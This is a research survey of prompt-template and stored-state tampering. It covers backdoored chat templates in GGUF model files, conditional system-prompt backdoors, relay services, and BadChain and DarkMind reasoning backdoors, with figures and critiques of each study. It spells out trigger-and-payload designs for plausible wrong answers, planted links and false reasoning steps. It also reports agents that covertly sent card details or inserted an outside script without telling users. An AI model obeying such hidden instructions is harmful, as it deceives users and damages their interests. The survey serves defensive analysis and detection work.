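# Tampered prompt templates and stored state: how they redirect a language model's reasoning, and what can detect it

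## Where a prompt comes from and who can change it

A large language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the text already in the sequence determine those probabilities. In a working product, the user types only a small part of that text. Software around the model supplies the rest, which consists of standing instructions, worked examples, saved conversation and formatting. Prompt tampering is the unauthorised editing of this surrounding text, which can change what the model concludes without changing its weights.

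Weights change only in training. The training program feeds the model text and measures how badly it predicts each next token. This error is called the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a huge body of text. The weights are fixed during inference, when the model answers users. Apart from the randomness in picking tokens, everything that differs between requests comes from the input text.

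### From a question to an answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide the handling of a request into eight stages. The user submits a question. The application code, or wrapper, looks up which tools are available and sends a combined prompt to the model, which may also draw on document stores and memory. The model returns an interim response with a plan for using tools. The wrapper runs the tools, assembles a final prompt from the results, collects the model's final response and delivers it. In this sequence, the wrapper composes a prompt twice, and the user writes only part of it.

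The other ingredients are the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages), any worked examples, and stored state, which is the conversation history, earlier reasoning and agent memory that the wrapper saves and sends back to the model. Stored state is needed because the model keeps nothing between calls. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) points out that most interfaces to language models are stateless by default, so developers have to store the conversation themselves.

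At this point the prompt is still a list of records, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content, but the model needs a single string of tokens. A chat template, which is a small program often written in the Jinja2 language, converts the records into that string, called the rendered prompt. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* gives an example with two records. The system record holds an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user record holds the question "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" Rendering replaces the records with one string that contains, in order, a marker that opens the system turn, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, another end marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there and, because of the one-sentence system instruction,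 explains in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food.

Markers differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform much worse. Developers therefore ship a template with each model, and few users think of replacing it. The markers are also the only structure the model receives. They label text as the operator's or the user's, but the token sequence doesn't record who put it there.

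Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. A program can store and reuse this text too. Hugging Face documents a setting that puts the opening words of a reasoning passage in the prompt, so the model continues reasoning that it did not start.

### How a change in the prompt reaches the answer

Let x be the rendered prompt, r the reasoning and y the answer. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, write the probability of getting a particular reasoning text and a particular answer as a product:

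P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The vertical bar means "given". The model produces the reasoning given the prompt, and then the answer given both the prompt and the reasoning. Both terms on the right depend on the model's weights, which do not change. An attacker replaces the prompt x with an edited version, x′, chosen to make some flawed reasoning and the wrong answer it leads to as probable as possible.

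As a hypothetical example, suppose that under the clean prompt the model reasons soundly 95% of the time, and that it answers correctly 98% of the time after sound reasoning and 10% of the time after flawed reasoning. Its overall accuracy is about 94%. If an edit to the prompt cuts the share of sound reasoning to 10% and changes nothing else, accuracy drops to about 19%, even though the model is as likely as before to answer correctly from the same reasoning. Because x also appears in P(y | x, r), an edit can also change the answer directly, so that reasoning that looks sound is followed by a wrong answer. In a long conversation or an agent's task, the effect can carry forward because the r and y saved from one step become part of the x for the next.

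A defender can look for tampering in x, r or y. An artefact check examines x, or the template, prompt and stored state that go into it, before the model processes them. A process-level check examines the steps in r. An output-level check examines y, or the probabilities of the generated tokens. Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

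### Who can edit the prompt

| Who | What they can edit | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributor of model files | The chat template inside the file | An account on a public model hub |
| Insider | System prompt, examples, wrapper code | Permission to change prompts, or a way around the review |
| Intruder in a prompt database | Stored prompts and anything else in the database | A flaw that allows writing |
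| Relay service | The whole request, and the reply | Customers who send their traffic through it |
| Someone with write access to logs | Conversation history, reasoning traces, agent memory | Write permission on the store that the wrapper reloads |

Of the people who can change a prompt template, a redistributor needs the least access to other people's systems. Model developers typically release full-precision weights, which volunteers convert into the smaller files that people run. The dominant format, GGUF, stores the weights and template in one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads such a file, replaces the template and publishes the result, without ever accessing the victim's machine. The new template adds a hidden instruction (the payload) to the model's context whenever a chosen phrase or condition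 (the trigger) appears in the conversation. This is called an inference-time backdoor, and it changes the model's behaviour while leaving the weights unchanged. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt templates alongside model checkpoints and software packages as points of attack in the supply chain.

In one public case of insider tampering, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on 14 May 2025. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company also said the change had circumvented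 its code review for prompts, and it promised measures to stop employees from making such edits. The account is xAI's own, but it shows that one edit was enough to redirect a widely used product.

The best-documented case of a writable prompt database comes from CodeWall, a security firm with a product to sell. Its post *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that on 28 February 2026 the firm's automated agent found an unprotected entry point in Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, and within two hours could read and write the whole production database. That database held the system prompts, so a single command could have rewritten them, though CodeWall does not claim to have done so. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, McKinsey confirmed the flaw, said it had fixed it within hours, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. That finding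 concerns the confidentiality of data, whereas prompt tampering depends on write access. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the number of writable system prompts as 95, but CodeWall's own post counts 95 "configs", which include both prompts and model settings. A database with audit logging switched on would record an edit to the prompts, so CodeWall's claim that such an edit would leave no log trail is too broad.

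Relays are intermediaries that resell access to several companies' models through one interface, often more cheaply. A relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, so it can change the instructions on the way. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened responses. However, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Either hidden text added to the prompt or inflated token counts could explain the surplus, and the researchers could not tell which from their measurements. The screening is also weak evidence against attacks that activate only under certain conditions, because the test requests were a fixed, harmless set and the researchers could not see what the relays sent upstream. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers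 in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious relays in the wild that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets, though it is unknown how common such relays are.

Write access to logs matters only if the wrapper reads them back, as it routinely does with conversation history. Guo and Cai outline a scenario in which a developer builds on a popular framework, the framework relies on a third-party library to manage conversation history, and an attacker exploits a flaw in that library. The Lilli database also held 46.5 million chat messages. In any application that reloads its history from such a table, an intruder could change what the model appears to have said earlier without touching the system prompt.

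### How this differs from poisoned training data and prompt injection

Attackers plant the older kind of backdoor during training. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker adds a trigger to training samples so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen output. From the outside, this can look the same as a tampered prompt, since the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and as the attacker intended on the trigger. But the association is stored in the weights, so it stays with the model in every application, whatever prompt the operator uses. The attacker also needs access to the training data or the means to fine-tune the model. With a tampered prompt, an operator who finds the edit can remove the attack by restoring the old text.

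Like prompt tampering, ordinary prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it uses a different channel. Zhang and colleagues define it as untrusted content, such as a user's message, a retrieved document or a tool's output, that enters the context and overrides the intended instructions. The standard example is a web page with a hidden order to make a payment. The attacker puts text in a place meant for data, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction, and a filter can inspect that place. Prompt tampering alters the instructions themselves, or the record of the model's earlier output and reasoning. Tampering also lasts longer in Guo and Cai's comparison, where an injected user message compromises the answer to that input or similar ones, while a poisoned system prompt can affect every later user.

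Fogel and colleagues set out the same contrasts in a table, which marks system-prompt attacks as not persisting when the operator reloads the model. That is too optimistic for a prompt stored in a database, because the wrapper will fetch the same altered row after the restart. Injection and tampering can also overlap. If an agent saves a malicious web page to its memory, the injected text becomes part of its stored state.

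### Three properties to test separately

The attacks that worry researchers most combine three properties. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so monitors that track loss or gradients during training cannot detect them. The model behaves normally without the trigger, which is called dormancy. When the trigger is present, the model gives wrong but plausible answers.

A backdoored template can be completely dormant when its trigger is absent, rendering exactly the same prompt as the clean template and giving the model nothing unusual to respond to. A conditional instruction in a system prompt is present on every request, and the model has to determine whether the condition holds. It may do so incorrectly, so researchers have to measure how reliably the instruction stays dormant.

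Fogel and colleagues asked a model what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for his son. With the clean template, the model correctly answered the priesthood, but when the backdoor was triggered, it answered just as fluently that Tesla was to become a medical doctor. The wrong answer is plausible enough that a reader who did not already know the right one would have no reason to doubt it.

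An attack can have some of these properties without the others. Grok's weights were presumably untouched in May 2025, but the edit had no trigger and the answers were absurd. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Grok answering a question about a baseball player's salary with a discussion of South African racial politics. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. Guo and Cai describe an instruction that lowers every score in a sentiment-rating task by a fixed amount. It has no trigger either, but each score taken alone could pass for a genuine rating.

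## Backdoors in the chat template shipped with a model

### How the template travels with the weights

A GGUF file has three parts. The header identifies the format and gives the number of entries that follow. The metadata is a list of named values, including the model's architecture, the settings of its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and the chat template, which is a string of text. The weights take up the rest of the file and account for nearly all of its size. An inference engine, the program that runs the model, reads the template when it loads the file and executes it on every request.

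Third parties often repackage models because the full-precision weights that developers publish need more memory than most computers have. Volunteers quantise the model, storing each weight in fewer bits, which cuts its size by 50–75% (Fogel, 2025, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*). They often publish several versions at different levels of compression, and others copy them. In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantised models, about 88% of them in the GGUF format (Fogel, 2026, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*). The files carry no signature or record of their origin, so users tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety. An unusual template doesn't stand out, since models that call tools or process images often need their own.

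Both posts come from Pillar Security, a company that sells a product for finding tampered model files. In the first, from July 2025, Fogel altered the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, so that the model added a malicious script to web pages it wrote but answered other requests normally. Pillar also found that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template of the first file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in another compressed version of the model. The platform's security scans did not flag the altered file. Hugging Face replied on 13 June 2025 that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for what they download.

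Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, describes a survey for the data-analysis company Splunk that extracted the metadata of roughly 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face and compared the templates inside the files with those the repositories display. The differences were stylistic or structural, none was malicious, and Hodgkinson calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". The survey is good evidence that tampering was not widespread in January 2026, but weaker evidence that there was none, because removing duplicates and "structural noise" left only about 50 templates to inspect closely, while Fogel counts around 2,600 models with distinct templates. Removing exact duplicates would not discard an altered template, but the rest of the filtering, which Hodgkinson does not explain, might have.

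### What the altered template does

Fogel and colleagues define the attack in terms of a clean template T, an altered template T′, a trigger τ and a payload π. Let m be the conversation and u the latest user message in it. The altered template then behaves as follows:

T′(m) = T(m), if τ does not occur in u

T′(m) = T(π + m), if τ occurs in u

Here π + m is the same conversation with the payload placed before the operator's system prompt. The payload becomes part of the system turn, which developers train the model to treat as authoritative. The user doesn't see the payload because the template runs after they send the message.

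The backdoor's dormancy follows from the first line. Without the trigger, both templates produce the same prompt, and the weights are the same, so each possible answer has the same probability under the tampered model as under the clean one. A benchmark cannot distinguish the two models unless one of its questions contains the trigger.

An attacker wants a trigger phrase that the intended victims will type on their own but that testers will probably miss. Suppose a phrase appears in one ordinary request in 10,000. A benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen requests would miss it about 90% of the time, but an application handling a million requests would activate the backdoor about 100 times, without the attacker being present. Fogel and colleagues used short, ordinary phrases such as "please answer precisely", which a user might well add to a factual question.

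Template backdoors differ from an earlier weakness in chat templates, which Patrick Peng demonstrated in 2024. He showed that a malicious template could run arbitrary code on the computer that loaded it, through a popular Python package for running GGUF files. The fix was to restrict what a template can execute. That doesn't stop template backdoors, because they need only conditions and text operations, which legitimate templates also use. However, anyone who compares the template with the developer's original can see the added lines.

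### Wrong answers to factual questions

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models, ranging from about 1 billion to 72 billion weights, from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse. The questions came from SQuAD, a public dataset with short reference answers, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence answer. The trigger was the phrase "Please answer precisely", and the payload was an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers in a confident tone. The models used greedy decoding, which removes the usual randomness by always picking the most probable next token.

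Each model answered 500 questions under each of four conditions, making 36,000 answers in all. The clean template without the trigger phrase measures the model's normal accuracy. The clean template with the phrase tests whether the phrase itself affects the answers. The altered template without the phrase tests whether the backdoor stays dormant, and the altered template with the phrase is the attack.

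Mean accuracy fell from 0.896 in the normal condition to 0.148 under attack. In the other two conditions, it stayed within about 0.017 of normal on average. Most of that small deviation seems to come from the trigger phrase, not the altered template. Fogel and colleagues give separate figures for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. On llama.cpp, the study's main engine, adding the phrase under the clean template changed these models' accuracy by 0.010 to 0.028. Altering the template without adding the phrase changed it by at most 0.002, or one question in 500. The prompts in that comparison should have been identical, so the difference presumably comes from small numerical variations between runs.

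The effect of the attack varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B got one question in 500 right, and the median model got about one in ten. Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly, but even that drop from its normal 90% is much larger than chance could explain.

The triggered model's claim that Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor is plausible because it names a respectable career for the period and has the same form as the correct answer. Among Llama-3.1-8B's other wrong answers, many readers would notice that it named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*, but very few would notice that it changed the year Tesla arrived in the United States from 1884 to 1881.

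Fogel and colleagues report that the errors were consistently fluent and subtle. Their accuracy score cannot confirm this, because it only records whether an answer matches the reference after normalisation, so absurd and convincing wrong answers count the same. The test shows that the payload changed the answers, but not whether the model reasoned to a false conclusion or had the right answer and replaced it at the end.

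### Planted links

The second test used a request for references as the trigger. The payload was an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker, in one of three forms: visible in the text, hidden in a comment that browsers do not display, or encoded so that a filter searching for the address would miss it. No model produced the address in any form without an active backdoor. Under attack, the mean success rate was 0.9 for visible links, 0.81 for hidden ones and 0.67 for encoded ones.

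| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Visible links, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.718 | 0.192 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.916 | 0.102 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.072 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.972 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.904 | 0.172 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.922 | 0.098 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.904 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.900 | 0.676 | 1.00 |
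| Qwen3-8B | 0.928 | 0.296 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.858 | 0.026 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-8B | 0.884 | 0.292 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.898 | 0.110 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.944 | 0.052 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.938 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | 0.872 | 0.170 | 0.98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.900 | 0.220 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.758 | 0.044 | 1.00 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.952 | 0.066 | 0.99 |

The figures for encoded links deserve some caution. Each is reportedly based on 100 queries, yet all eighteen are multiples of 0.2, which would be very unlikely if the queries were independent. This suggests that the queries fell into a few groups, with identical outcomes within each group. If so, the paper's confidence intervals are too narrow. The differences between models are also erratic: Llama-3.1-8B never produced the encoded address, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B did so 80% of the time. The rates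 for visible links show no such pattern.

### Different inference engines

Fogel and colleagues repeated both tests with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack was below 0.10 in all twelve combinations of model and engine. Success rates for planted links varied more; for Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged from 0.545 on Ollama to 0.670 on vLLM.

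This consistency follows from the definition. The engine renders the template before the model starts computing, so every engine that uses the altered template gives the model the same altered prompt. An engine that ignores the template in the file is not affected, so Fogel and colleagues' claim that the choice of engine offers no protection applies only to engines that load the bundled template. Fogel notes that engines can supply their own templates for many standard models, and considers those models a lower risk. Models that call tools are more likely to depend on the bundled template.

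### Hijacked agents

An agent is a language model that a program lets act through tools, for example to send messages or make payments. A planted instruction can therefore make an agent take an action as well as write a wrong sentence. The agent tests are the study's main addition since its shorter version, which the ICLR 2026 conference site lists as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*.

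Fogel and colleagues report 3,868 episodes across two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. AgentDojo gives the agent tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel, and checks whether it completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Agent Security Bench gives agents in ten professional roles a set of legitimate tools and one attacker's tool. The payload was an instruction to carry out the attacker's task or use the attacker's tool.

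| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, attack | Agent Security Bench, clean template | Agent Security Bench, altered template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | at most 0.008 | 0.609 | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.008 | 0.689 | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-8B | at most 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.158 |

The backdoor stayed dormant without the trigger, but its success under attack depended heavily on the model and the task. GPT-OSS-20B was the easiest model to hijack on AgentDojo, but on Agent Security Bench it used the attacker's tool in only a third of episodes. It also used that tool in about a sixth of episodes with a clean template, so the backdoor accounts for only part of that rate. Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's banking tasks 78.6% of the time but the travel tasks only 22.3%.

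Qwen3-8B had the lowest attack success rates on both benchmarks. Fogel and colleagues examined the failed attacks on AgentDojo and attribute the low rate to how the model executes tasks, not to any safety property. In about 28% of the failed attacks, the model used up its token allowance before acting, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. Those failures look accidental, but in another 46% it reasoned only about the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction, which is harder to dismiss as an accident. In the successful attacks, its reasoning explicitly mentioned the payload. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the payload for the other two included ready-made details for the tool call and Qwen3-8B's did not.

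The hijacked agents completed fewer of their users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Mistral-8B's completion rate fell from 35.0% to 15.7% under attack, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 54.4% to 34.0%. A user might notice this drop even without seeing the attacker's action.

Two case studies show attacks that would be harder to notice. In one, an open-source browsing agent running on Qwen3-14B bought two items from a mock shop. The fields of the payment form triggered the backdoor in the template, so the user did not have to type a particular phrase. In all four attack trials, the agent sent the fictitious card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. In the other case study, the coding agent OpenHands built a web application and was then asked to make it ready for production. It did the requested work but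 also inserted a script from an outside server, and it did not mention the script in its explanation.

These cases show that the attack is possible, but there are too few trials to give much idea of how often it works. An attack that works half the time would succeed in four trials out of four about 6% of the time. The instructions for reproducing the shopping test also load the altered template through a command-line option, so the test shows what the template does once it is running. It doesn't show whether a default installation would load the template from the model file.

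### BadTemplate: an instruction that is always present

In the attack by Fogel and colleagues, code in the template looks for the trigger, and the model receives the payload only if the code finds it. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has the template add a conditional instruction to the system prompt on every request and relies on the model to check the condition, so the backdoor could activate without the trigger.

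The altered template is part of the tokenizer, which developers also distribute with models in formats other than GGUF. In February 2026 Fogel called the risk in other formats an open question, and BadTemplate shows that at least one other route works.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models (Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-7B, Yi-1.5-34B, Mistral-Small and Phi-3.5-mini) and three that they treat as closed (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2). All nine classified texts from five datasets, which cover film reviews, text-message spam, news topics, encyclopedia entries and product reviews. The backdoor instruction was to assign a chosen label to any text containing the trigger, which was either the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie". They could not alter the closed models' tokenizers, so they put the same instruction directly in the system prompt for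 those models.

Their success rates can't be compared directly with those of Fogel and colleagues because some of the test texts already belonged to the attacker's chosen category. A model that ignored the instruction and classified every text correctly would still score 50% with two categories and about 17% with six. Phi-3.5-mini's 47% on film reviews is therefore no evidence of an effect. Llama-3.1-70B followed the single-word attack almost perfectly on film reviews (99.6%), spam (100%) and news (nearly 100%), but much less often on product reviews (35.6%). With the sentence as trigger, it scored 13.3% on product reviews, below the rate for a clean model.

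In most cases the instruction had little effect on untriggered inputs. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on them stayed within about one percentage point of normal on all five datasets. Mistral-Small was an exception on spam. The single-word attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered messages, but accuracy on untriggered messages fell from 77.3% to 51.8%. The two categories were equally common, so a model that gave every message the attacker's label would score about 50%. The high success rate may therefore mean that the model ignored the condition and always followed the instruction. An operator could detect this failure with an ordinary accuracy test, without knowing the trigger.

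Accuracy rose in some cases. With the hidden instruction in place, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on untriggered spam messages rose from 60% to 69%, which shows that the instruction affects behaviour even when the trigger is absent. The attack by Fogel and colleagues avoids such side effects because the untriggered prompt contains no hidden text.

In further tests on Llama-3.1-70B, the attack worked better on all five datasets when the instruction was in the system turn than when it was in the user's turn. This supports Fogel and colleagues' view that the payload's privileged position matters. The trigger was least effective in the middle of a text, which makes sense if the model has to find it, whereas template code searching for the phrase would find it anywhere.

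Both studies changed the models' outputs considerably without changing any weights, but neither tested reasoning. A wrong category label is even weaker evidence of tampering than a wrong sentence, because the label is always one of the permitted answers and a single misclassification looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Are models that follow instructions better easier to exploit?

Fogel and colleagues argue that the more faithfully a model follows instructions, the more reliably a template backdoor controls it, and that deploying more capable models will increase the risk. The attack puts an instruction where the model has learned to expect legitimate ones, without confusing the model or exploiting a defect in it. Training a model to follow instructions better should therefore make it follow the attacker's instructions better too. In their limitations section, however, they say that the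 study finds a correlation and does not establish a cause.

Some of their data fit the claim. In the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy under attack falls with every increase in size. Llama's accuracy falls from 0.192 at 1 billion weights to 0.002 at 70 billion, and its success rate for visible links rises from 0.39 to 1.00. Larger models in a family usually follow instructions better, but they also usually know more. A model may need to know the right answer to avoid it consistently, so comparing sizes alone cannot separate the two explanations.

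Newer models do not fit the claim as well. Qwen3-8B kept an accuracy of 0.296 under attack, three times that of the older Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4-mini kept slightly more than Phi-3.1-mini. Qwen3-4B is the most puzzling case because it inserted the visible link every time but still answered two-thirds of the factual questions correctly. It evidently could follow a hidden instruction, so the content of the instruction must have mattered. One untested explanation is that its training to answer correctly conflicted with an instruction to answer wrongly, while nothing conflicted with adding a link.

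The direct evidence for the correlation is thin. Fogel and colleagues cite SORRY-Bench scores as a measure of how well models follow instructions, but SORRY-Bench was designed to test whether models refuse unsafe requests. The table they refer to for the comparison lists refusal rates on a different set of harmful prompts, so readers cannot use it to check the correlation.

Wang and colleagues make the same argument by comparing open and closed models. With the single-word trigger, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached at least 99.8% on all five datasets and GPT-4o-mini at least 92.5%, well above most results for open models. They speculate that the closed models follow instructions better, but did not measure this. The groups also differ in other ways. For instance, the three larger open models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and the closed models received the instruction directly through the system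 prompt. Among the open models, DeepSeek-7B had the best result on product reviews with the single-word trigger, at 78.8%, although its normal accuracy on that dataset was the lowest of the six.

A proper test would train copies of one base model to follow instructions to different degrees, then run the same attack on each copy and check that its factual knowledge had not changed. It would also need several payloads, because Qwen3-4B's results differed so much between the two payloads in the existing study.

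## Altered system prompts, worked examples and wrappers in running applications

The payloads in the template studies specify what a model should output but not how it should reason. In other attacks, the attacker also plants a false reasoning step, or a rule for producing one, and the model follows it to a wrong answer. These attacks don't require a tampered model file. The planted text can be in the worked examples or system prompt of any application, including one built on a closed model that its developer can access only over the internet.

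### A false step in the worked examples

Developers often put a few solved problems in the prompt ahead of the user's question. Each has a question, reasoning steps and an answer. The model imitates the pattern, which makes it more accurate on problems that take several steps. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, turned this imitation into a backdoor. Their attack alters some of the examples by adding a trigger to the question, inserting one false step after the correct ones and changing the answer to match. If q is the question, s₁ to sₘ are the steps, a is the answer and t is the trigger, the two kinds of example look like this:

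clean example: q, s₁, …, sₘ, a

altered example: q + t, s₁, …, sₘ, s*, a*

The other examples are unaltered, so the extra step s* appears only with the trigger. When a user's question contains the trigger, the model adds the same step to its reasoning.

*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates BadChain with a problem about how much money children can make from strawberries they picked. Betty picked 16, another child picked 36, and Natalie picked 18, half as many as the second child. The model adds these to get 70, divides by 7 strawberries per jar to get 10 jars, and multiplies by $4 per jar to get $40, which is correct. If the trigger is present and the attacker has chosen a factor of 2.1, as Xiang and colleagues did, the model then multiplies $40 by 2.1 and answers $84. Each calculation is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find no mistake, even though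 nothing in the question justifies multiplying by 2.1.

The attack depends on the false step. Earlier attacks of this kind changed the answers in the examples without adding a step to account for them, and they succeeded at most 18.3% of the time on the same tasks. If an example has four sound steps that lead to $40 and then gives the answer as $84, it contains no operation that the model can copy to a new problem. The step "multiply by 2.1" can be applied to any result. Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. Its answer described the phrase as a signal for a specific extra operation when the examples included the false step, but gave the phrase no significant role when they didn't.

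The experiments covered four models and six datasets. On the three sets of math problems (GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv), the attack multiplied the answer by 2.1. On the multiple-choice questions in CSQA, it changed the answer to the next letter. On the true-or-false questions in StrategyQA, it swapped true and false. In the sixth task, Letter, the model has to join the last letters of several words, and the attack reversed the order of those letters.

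The results include two success rates. The headline rate is the share of responses that contain the false step. The stricter rate is the share that end in exactly the answer the attacker wanted, which usually requires the model to find the right result before distorting it. The figures below are averages over the six datasets, both methods of generating the reasoning and, for the attack, two kinds of trigger.

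| Model | Accuracy without attack | False step appears | Exact target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 57.9% | 76.6% | 38% |
| PaLM2 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 83% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. The headline rate mostly fits this conclusion, although PaLM2 was about ten points less accurate than GPT-3.5 and slightly easier to attack. The stricter rate rises with accuracy across all four models, but it would rise even if every model copied the false step equally often, because a weaker model more often applies that step to an answer that was already wrong. On MATH, Llama2 reproduced the step in 89.1% of responses to the phrase trigger but reached the target answer in only 6.7%. All four models are several generations old, so these rates are better evidence of how the attack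 works than of how often it would succeed today.

A common way to make reasoning more reliable is to generate several solutions and take the majority answer. With ten solutions per question, this gave no protection. The false step appeared at least as often as with a single solution in 41 of 48 comparisons. All ten solutions start from the same altered examples, so they contain the same errors, which the majority vote then selects.

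The backdoor reduced accuracy on questions without the trigger more in some models than in others. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K was 91.1% with the altered examples, against 91.2% normally. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH fell from 59.6% to 49.1% when the trigger was a phrase and to 42.6% when it was a meaningless symbol. Llama2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 30.5% with the phrase. An operator who measured accuracy before and after such an edit would notice the drops in GPT-3.5 and Llama2 without knowing the trigger.

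The trigger's position could also matter. In the altered examples, the trigger came at the end of the question. When Xiang and colleagues moved it to the middle of the user's question, the attack's success rate with GPT-4 on GSM8K fell from 97.0% to 6.0%. When they moved it to the beginning, the rate was 10.0%. On StrategyQA and Letter, the position made almost no difference.

As a defence, they tried breaking the link between the steps and the answer. Shuffling the steps within each example cut GPT-4's rate on GSM8K to 37.7%, but doing the same to clean examples lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling individual words cut the rate to 0.4% and accuracy to 53.5%, which defeats the purpose of including examples. Park and colleagues' STAR instead tries to detect BadChain from the probabilities of the generated tokens.

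BadChain is hard to carry out because the attacker has to alter the examples and also get the trigger into the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a malicious prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the traffic could do this. But an interceptor who can edit the question can often edit the reply too, and wouldn't need a backdoor. The attacker wouldn't have to insert the trigger if it were a word users type on their own, but BadChain seems to work poorly with ordinary words. Guo and colleagues tried the word "of" with GPT-4o on StrategyQA, where the attack was supposed to make the model answer "false", and it succeeded 52% of the time. If about half the correct answers are "false", a model that ignored the trigger would score about the same.

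### Triggers in the model's own working

DarkMind works without altering the user's question. The attacker is a developer who publishes a customised chatbot on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can combine an existing model with their own instructions. Among those instructions, the attacker hides one for the model to check its reasoning steps for a certain feature and change the calculation when the feature appears, so neither the user nor the attacker has to type the trigger.

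Suppose the rule is to add 1 to the first number in every addition. A user has 12 boxes in one room and 5 in another, each weighing 2 kg, and asks for the total weight. The model should compute 12 + 5 = 17 and then 17 × 2 = 34. Under the rule, it gets 18 boxes and 36 kg. The multiplication is correct for 18 boxes, and 36 kg is a believable weight. The rule doesn't affect questions that need only multiplication. A filter that scans users' messages for suspicious phrases finds nothing, because the addition first appears in the model's response.

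Guo and colleagues designed five triggers. Two take effect as soon as the feature appears, and change either the operation (subtracting where the problem calls for addition) or one of the numbers. In the other three, the model first finishes the correct solution, then reviews it for an operation, a common word or a single letter, and adds further steps if it finds one. The review makes activation more precise. In a test of the common-word trigger, GPT-4o wrongly activated the backdoor 13 times with the review and 44 times without it. Any condition that the model itself has to check risks false activation, and BadTemplate showed the same problem with Mistral-Small.

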